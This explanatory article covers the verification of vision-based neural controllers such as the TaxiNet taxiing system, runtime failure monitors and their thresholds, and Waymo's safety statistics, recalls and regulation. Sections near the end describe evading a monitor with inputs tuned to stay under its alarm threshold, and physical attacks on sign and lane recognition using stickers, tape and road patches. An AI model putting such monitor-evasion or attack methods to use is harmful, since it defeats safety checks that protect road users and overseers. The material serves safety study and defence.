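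With a perfect network, this system would have only two state variables and be fairly easy to verify. But even the smallest version of TaxiNet takes in a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. A specification must also define exactly which inputs are allowed, and nobody can write down which combinations of 128 numbers are pictures of a runway. It can allow a small change to every pixel of a given photograph, which is precise but leaves out skid marks and changes of lighting.

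### Replacing the camera with a generator

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates the images. (Sydney Katz led this work, while Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) The generator takes p, θ and two further numbers, z₁ and z₂, which allow for differences between images from the same p and θ, such as whether the camera sees a dash of the centreline or a gap.

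The training method is called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. One network produces images, a second learns to distinguish them from the training images, and the first learns to produce images that the second misclassifies. The 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The researchers then trained a smaller ReLU network to reproduce the generator's images, because most verification tools required ReLU networks.

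Joining the generator to TaxiNet and the steering rule gives a function with four inputs instead of 128. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Divide the possible values of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, use a verification tool to find the smallest and largest steering angle for any state in the cell and any allowed z₁ and z₂.
3. Work out where the aircraft could be one time step later, and mark every cell that overlaps this range.
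4. Repeat from the marked cells.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft never leaves the runway if it starts anywhere on it with a reasonably small heading error. They also proved that the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there if it starts anywhere within 10 m and 10 degrees of the centreline. The proof failed for some cells near the edge where the aircraft points outwards and probably can't turn in time.

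### How far the proof depends on the generator

The proof covers every image the generator can produce from the allowed inputs, and no others. To check how well these images represent the training images, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the closest one the generator can produce. Even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. Another generator did much worse because it left out large parts of the centreline dashes.

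TaxiNet could still produce a different steering angle for a camera image than for its closest generated match. On this measure, a distance of 1 equals changing one pixel from white to black. Spread evenly over 128 pixels, the same distance changes each pixel by about 23 brightness steps, almost three times the limit at which attacks defeat conventional CIFAR-10 classifiers.

The researchers also narrowed the range of z₁ and z₂ from ±1 to ±0.8 after their first verification results, because the generator often produced faulty images near the ends of the range. This was reasonable, but it means that they partly chose which images the proof covered.

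A larger gap comes from conditions that the training images leave out. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, simulated TaxiNet on the same runway at different times of day. From one starting state, the aircraft left the runway in the morning because TaxiNet mistook a marking at the side for the centreline, but it taxied safely at night, when the marking was too dim to cause this error. From another state, the aircraft failed only at night, when the centreline itself was too dim. The proof applies only to generated images, so these failures don't contradict it. But a generator trained without such a marking or lighting could not have revealed them.

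To find these failures, Chakraborty and colleagues recorded TaxiNet's response at about a million simulated states and trained another network to estimate, but not prove, which of them lead off the runway. This took about 15 hours, compared with an estimated 70 days to simulate a full run from every state.

### Tighter proofs and better generators

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, kept the generator and improved the proof. The earlier method ignored which steering angle went with which state, and it rounded the result outwards to whole cells after every step. They kept track of these pairings and treated two steps as one computation, which shrank the region where the aircraft ends up from 661 cells to 240. They caution that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

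Cai and colleagues also analysed a simulated car that uses a camera to brake for a stopped vehicle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, proved 2,669 of them safe and found collisions from 3,463, which left 38.7% undecided. In September 2026, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett used the same generator to prove 6,536 cells safe and find failures in the other 3,464 (*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*). This took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

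Akinwande and colleagues also built a new kind of generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities, such as the lighting. Researchers can then say which physical conditions a proof covers, whereas a range of ±0.8 for z₁ has no clear physical meaning. With 50,000 parameters, the generator reproduced unseen taxiing images more accurately than a GAN with 2.76 million. But the team used only simulated images, and they note that nothing formally guarantees that the generator's images match the real camera's.

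*Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) calculates limits on each pixel's value directly from geometric changes to objects in the scene, without needing a generator.

### Working with errors instead of images

Another approach leaves out the images and treats TaxiNet's output as the true state plus an error. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, measured TaxiNet's errors on simulated test images and set limits that covered a chosen share of them. They then computed the most harmful sequence of errors within those limits. An aircraft that starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the limits cover up to 99.68% of the measured errors. At 99.7%, the worst sequence takes it off the runway, although other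 constants in the steering rule would have kept it safe.

The remaining 0.32% matters over a whole run. If TaxiNet processes one image per second and the errors are independent, about 6% of 20-second runs contain at least one error beyond the limits. A single large error doesn't necessarily take the aircraft off the runway, so the risk of that may be much lower than 6%, but the proof doesn't establish how low.

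Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, used probabilities instead of limits. They divided heading into three ranges and position into five, ran Boeing's TaxiNet on 11,108 images, and counted how often it mistook one range for another. When the aircraft pointed roughly straight ahead, for example, TaxiNet placed the heading in the correct range 67.5% of the time. A standard program then used these frequencies to calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within a given number of steps.

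This calculation draws a new, independent error at each step. But a misleading marking can stay in view for several seconds and cause errors that add up in the same direction, so the calculated probability could be too low. Păsăreanu and colleagues also assume that images in operation follow the same distribution as their test images.

### Monitoring in operation

A runtime monitor can help in conditions that a proof does not cover. It usually has a detector that scores each input, and it raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The score may measure how far an image lies from the training images, or come from a small network that takes the policy's internal signals as input. A network's own confidence is a poor score because it can be high even for inputs far from the training data.

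Păsăreanu and colleagues checked images using rules about TaxiNet's internal signals that tend to hold when its errors are large. Among the 82.1% of images that passed, TaxiNet placed the heading in the correct range 76% of the time, compared with 70% for all images. If an image fails the check, the system takes another image, and it stops or enters a safe mode after several failures in a row.

However, the danger of an error depends on the aircraft's position as well as the error's size. An estimate that is 2 m wrong matters little at the centre of the runway but may be serious near the edge. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (2023) found that neither TaxiNet's prediction error nor disagreement within an ensemble reliably identified the states that led off the runway. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore labelled each of their detector's training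 images as dangerous if the aircraft would leave the runway from that state with TaxiNet in control.

### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction sets the threshold from held-out data. Suppose engineers have 99 safe runs that they did not use to train the detector. They record the highest score in each run, sort the 99 values, and set the threshold at the 95th smallest. If a new safe run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top five, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5%.

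This limit applies to whole runs. If engineers instead allowed a 5% false-alarm rate for each image, a run of 20 independent images would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Safe runs can't be used to estimate how many dangerous ones the detector will miss, so to limit misses, Chakraborty and colleagues calibrated their threshold on images labelled as dangerous. With 99 of these images, a threshold at the fifth-lowest score misses at most 5% of new dangerous images from the same source.

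The same method can set error limits for a proof. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses limits that vary with the state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calibrates a taxiing network that sorts images into 15 combinations of position and heading.

All these guarantees require new data to come from the same source as the calibration data. *Foresight* (2026), which presents a failure detector for robot arms, acknowledges this limitation. They can therefore fail in unfamiliar conditions, which are a main reason for having a monitor. The percentages are also averages over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set may do worse.

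### Most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 in 1,000 runs is dangerous, and a detector raises an alarm in 95% of dangerous runs and 5% of safe ones. In 100,000 runs, it raises an alarm in 95 of the 100 dangerous runs and 4,995 of the 99,900 safe ones. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are correct.

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Setting a threshold for that rate by conformal prediction takes about 1,000 held-out safe runs. Whether it is acceptable for only 2% of alarms to be right depends on what an alarm triggers. Taking another picture causes almost no disruption, but stopping on a busy taxiway in 5% of runs would be a serious nuisance.

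### Switching to a backup while there is room

An alarm is useful only if something safer can take over. The backup in the 2023 work slows the aircraft at each alarm and stops it if the alarms continue. In the two examples described in that work, the aircraft left the runway under TaxiNet alone but stayed on it with the backup.

The timing of the switch matters as much as the backup itself. Suppose the aircraft moves at 5 m/s and points 20 degrees away from the centreline. If it is 5 m from the centreline, it has 14.6 m of travel left before the 10 m limit and can stop in time by braking at 0.86 m/s². At 9 m, it has only 2.9 m left and must brake five times as hard. A two-second delay after an alarm at 5 m would use up more than two thirds of the 14.6 m.

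The switch must therefore happen while the backup can still recover the aircraft. Engineers can compute the recoverable states in advance with reachability analysis, but the monitor then needs to know where the aircraft is. If TaxiNet provides the only position estimate, an error in that estimate can make a switch necessary and also keep the monitor from detecting the need for it. An independent position sensor or an early, cautious alarm would help.

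### What detectors achieve on robot arms

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) marked when each simulated run of a vision-language-action policy started to go wrong, for example when the robot arm missed an object or got stuck. They trained a small network on the policy's internal signals to recognise such moments before the robot carries out the next action. An earlier detector, SAFE, treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the normal beginning.

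The table shows results on seven tasks that the detectors were not trained on. Each score is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen failing case above a randomly chosen normal one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Policy | Runs that failed | SAFE, single moments | FailureSpot, single moments | SAFE, whole runs | FailureSpot, whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 18.6% | 76.6% | 90.5% | 67.7% | 81.8% |
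| π0-FAST | 38.6% | 81.9% | 85.8% | 69.5% | 82.6% |
| OpenVLA | 46.2% | 64.7% | 63.0% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The new detector works fairly well on π0 and its variant π0-FAST, but for whole runs of OpenVLA it is no better than guessing. The researchers suggest this is partly because OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, while their training method relies partly on comparing overlapping chunks of actions.

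These policies also fail far more often than an aircraft could be allowed to. π0 fails 18.6% of the time. At that rate, 81% of the alarms from the detector in the earlier example (95% detection, 5% false alarms) would be correct, instead of 2%.

Ma and colleagues report that, at the most accurate threshold, the average alarm in failed runs came before the average start of failure. This is encouraging, but an average can hide late alarms. They also give times as a share of the run, not in seconds, and seconds can matter, as the delayed takeovers after patch attacks on robot arms showed. They identified the threshold from the test results, which an operator could not do in advance.

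*Foresight* monitors a robot with a large model that predicts the effects of the robot's actions, and its tests include real robots. The model takes time to run, which may rule it out for fast movements. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training and calibrating a detector on deliberately altered scenes makes it more reliable when conditions change.

### Attackers can target the monitor too

None of the tests in *FailureSpot* involved an attacker. A detector takes the same input as the policy, so an attacker who knows both can search for a change that causes a large steering error while keeping the detector's score below the threshold. Conformal prediction does not protect against this, because the attacker's inputs do not come from the same source as the calibration data.

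In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten published detectors of adversarial inputs to image classifiers by tailoring attacks to each one. An independent sensor is harder to evade because the attacker has to deceive it separately.

### What aviation authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first guidance on machine learning in 2021 and extended it in 2024. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a learned component will operate and to show that the data represent those conditions. Developers must also show that the component performs well on new data and remains stable under small input changes, and they must monitor it in service. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications.

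The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out a plan rather than detailed requirements. It distinguishes components that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and favours gradual adoption, starting with lower-risk uses.

Existing safety rules still apply to the aircraft as a whole. For large airliners, a catastrophic failure may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Leaving a taxiway at 5 m/s would probably count as less severe and have a looser limit. Demonstrating the strictest rate with 95% confidence through testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. Even with a monitor that catches 95% of failures and a perfect backup, the learned controller could fail no more than once in 50 million hours to meet that rate.

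## Driverless cars in unusual road situations

TaxiNet is experimental, but partly learned systems already drive taxis on public roads. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, runs driverless cars in 15 US cities. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they have repeatedly mishandled a few uncommon situations.

### What is learned, and what surrounds it

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model with three main parts. An encoder combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, into a description of nearby objects. A vision-language model interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle on an otherwise clear road. A decoder predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car. The car runs smaller networks trained to imitate the large model. Training combines recorded driving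 with reinforcement learning in simulation.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and acts as a "hard backstop". The cars also carry detailed maps and can send questions to remote assistants. These checks resemble the monitors and fallbacks proposed for taxiing aircraft.

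The validation layer is also based on AI, and neither document reports how often it misses a dangerous path. The driving software, the simulator that tests it and the "critic" that searches for bad driving all derive from the same model, so they could share blind spots, as networks in an ensemble can.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In October 2025, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports of a Waymo car driving around such a bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) inferred from the fleet's mileage that similar incidents were likely. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

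Waymo gave its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature keeps the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the older feature made the car move on. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November and filed the recall in December.

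In this account, a changed prediction method interacted badly with an existing feature. The account does not mention missing training data, and Waymo reports that the behaviour appeared only with the August release. One possible inference is that the new predictions were poor for stopped buses because the training data covered them badly.

Incidents continued after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US accident investigator, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The error came from the remote assistant, and the system had requested help instead of acting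 without any sign of doubt, so this was not overgeneralisation in the sense used here.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. The inquiry will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

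### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began public freeway rides in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. The following spring, its cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times on three days. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's chronology:

- On 11 April one car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did so. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures.
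- On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again.
- In June the company updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow down when a car might be in one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

The problem returned in the autumn, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market, its second freeway halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series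 Of Incidents*). Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo attributes the spring incidents to "failing to recognize the construction zone", to wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or to both. The first cause is consistent with the software encountering closures unlike those in its training, especially since freeway service was new. The second is a bad choice between two dangers, which could happen even if the system recognised the cones. The recall report does not state which cause applied to which car or what the training data contained. The problem's return suggests that the June update did not cover enough kinds of closure, but a separate fault could also explain it.

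In April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a flooded road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping. The car had detected the hazard, so better recognition alone would not have corrected its response.

| Recall | Behaviour | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
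| December 2025, 3,067 cars | Drove on before a school bus had withdrawn its stop signals | Software update, completed before the recall |
| May 2026, 3,791 cars | Slowed but did not stop for a flooded lane | At first, limits on where and when the cars drive |
| July 2026, 3,871 cars | Drove at speed in freeway construction zones | Software update, better information on planned closures and more remote assistance |
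| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Still in development when Waymo announced the recall |
| November 2026 | Mishandled intersections with manual traffic control | Update reportedly already in the cars |

The two November entries follow The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

### How Waymo calculates its safety record

Through June 2026 the cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The human figure comes from several steps:

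1. Take police records of injury crashes in the areas where Waymo operates, for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.
2. Count the vehicles involved and divide by the miles that all such vehicles drove. A collision between two cars counts twice because both cars contribute miles.
3. Raise the rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people are estimated not to report to the police.
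4. Give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since crash rates vary from place to place.

The third step depends on a national estimate that may not fit every city. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. But Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag deployed, and these also show an 82% reduction, so the large advantage doesn't depend on that estimate.

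The independent Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined about 50 million miles of Waymo driving from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but more in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, so they don't necessarily conflict.

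The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it represents actual driving rather than careful driving. It does not adjust for the time of day. It also leaves out freeways, where Waymo still has too few miles for a comparison, so the 82% figure is not evidence about the roads where California has barred the cars.

### Why the failures hardly affect the average

Counts of injury crashes exclude cases where a car illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, and they also exclude the 13 construction-zone incidents. Both kinds of incident were dangerous because a child or a road worker could have been in the way.

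Even failures that injure people can have little effect on the average. Suppose a situation occurs once every 100,000 miles, the cars mishandle it every time, and one mistake in 100 injures somebody. That would add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, raising Waymo's rate from 0.67 to 0.77 and shrinking its advantage from 82% to 80%. But over 271 million miles, the cars would have made this mistake about 2,700 times and caused 27 injury crashes.

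Waymo also pools the miles from all its software releases, which makes the statistics more reliable but a fault in a single release harder to detect. The August 2025 release was in wide use for about two months.

### What a record of zero can establish

As with random trials of a policy, if driverless cars travel N miles without a given kind of crash, we can be 95% confident that the rate of such crashes is below about 3/N per mile. If these crashes happen independently at a rate of λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in N miles is e^(−λN), which falls to 5% when λN is about 3.

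Waymo reports no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in three cities, which it presents as a 100% reduction in each. The bound on that reduction varies widely between the cities.

| City | Miles | Upper limit per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

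The data support a reduction of at least about 70% in Los Angeles, but only a small reduction in Austin. In Atlanta, they are consistent with a rate above the human rate.

It is even harder to show that driverless cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. If human drivers have roughly one per 100 million miles, driverless cars would have to travel about 300 million miles without any. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles to draw conclusions about fatalities.

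For an unusual situation, N should count encounters instead of miles. If a fleet drives a hundred million miles and encounters 30 closed ramps without a failure, that record is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10% per closed ramp. The bound also assumes independent events, but cars in a fleet run the same software, so thirty cars passing the same closure safely are closer to one test than to thirty. If one car misreads a closure, the next may too, and seven cars did enter construction lanes on a single day.

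### Altered signs and road markings

Road signs were an early target for physical attacks. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. Their classifier misread the sign in all the laboratory images and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. However, the classifier was a research network that only had to label signs and did not control a vehicle.

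Some attacks have worked on commercial cars. Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported in *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) that three small stickers on the road made a Tesla steer towards the oncoming lane. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee used black tape to lengthen the middle bar of the 3 on a 35 mph sign. Two 2016 Teslas read the limit as 85 mph and began to accelerate under cruise control. A newer version of the camera system did not misread the sign. Both demonstrations involved driver assistance, where a person is supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over.

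In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021), Takami Sato and colleagues designed road patches that look like dirt. In tests based on 80 recorded driving scenes, the patches made an openly available lane-keeping system leave its lane more than 97% of the time. The car left its lane in less than a second on average, too fast for most drivers to react.

Results from attacks on laboratory models often don't carry over to commercial cars. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Ningfei Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that published attacks could be completely reliable against a particular function of one commercial system but usually did much worse than expected. One reason is that many cars remember a sign once they have detected it. If an attack hides a sign in 95% of camera frames, and the car takes 30 independent frames while approaching, the sign stays hidden in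 all 30 only 21% of the time. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection may be enough.

Maps and lidar give Waymo's cars further protection. A map can show a permanent stop sign that stickers have disguised, and lidar can detect an obstacle that a pattern hides from the camera. This protection is partial, since researchers have designed objects that both camera and lidar networks miss. Maps help least with temporary signs and cones, which the cars have mishandled without any attacker. The printed patches used against robot arms show that optimised patterns can work outside simulation, but not how a car with several kinds of sensor would respond.

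In 2023, protesters in San Francisco deliberately immobilised driverless cars on public roads by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They only needed to know that the cars would stop, and did not have to optimise a pattern. There seems to be no well-known confirmed case of somebody using an optimised pattern to cause a crash in ordinary traffic, and none of the three detailed recall reports mentions deliberate interference. This lack of reports is only weak evidence that such an attack has never happened, because when a car misses an altered sign, there may be nothing to distinguish the attack from an ordinary error.

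### What regulators require, and what an update changes

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA acts mainly after a problem appears. Operators of driverless cars must report crashes to the agency, and Waymo's comparison uses data from these reports. The rule doesn't cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anything, and NHTSA learned of the first school-bus incident from the media. Once it knows of a problem, the agency can demand information, as it did from Waymo in December 2025, and press for a recall.

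States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California requires permits for driverless testing and for commercial service. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the freeway restriction applies to both of Waymo's permits, and KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will stay until the company corrects the problems. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, which creates a record even of violations that cause no crash.

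European Union rules from 2022 require more evidence before approval. The manufacturer of a fully automated vehicle must document how it identified and reduced the risks, and authorities audit its safety management and run tests. Once the vehicle is in service, the manufacturer must report safety problems. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers, which is stricter than the average in Waymo's benchmark.

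Waymo can update the software in its whole fleet in under two weeks, far faster than workshops can repair cars in a conventional recall. But the August 2025 release also spread a new fault through the fleet, and miles driven with older software are only indirect evidence about a new release. At Waymo's early 2026 pace of over 4 million miles a week, a release in use for eight weeks would accumulate about 32 million miles. Even with no fatal crashes, that mileage would only put an upper limit of about nine per 100 million miles on the fatal crash rate, far above the human rate.

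Evidence for a new release must therefore come mostly from simulation, tests and comparison with its predecessor. Waymo says it evaluates every release against acceptance criteria before deployment. In countries that apply United Nations Regulation 156, including EU members, authorities also audit how manufacturers manage updates. Manufacturers there must check whether an update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval and, if it does, obtain a new or extended approval. The United States does not apply this regulation, and NHTSA is examining the school-bus update in its current inquiry, a year after Waymo installed it.
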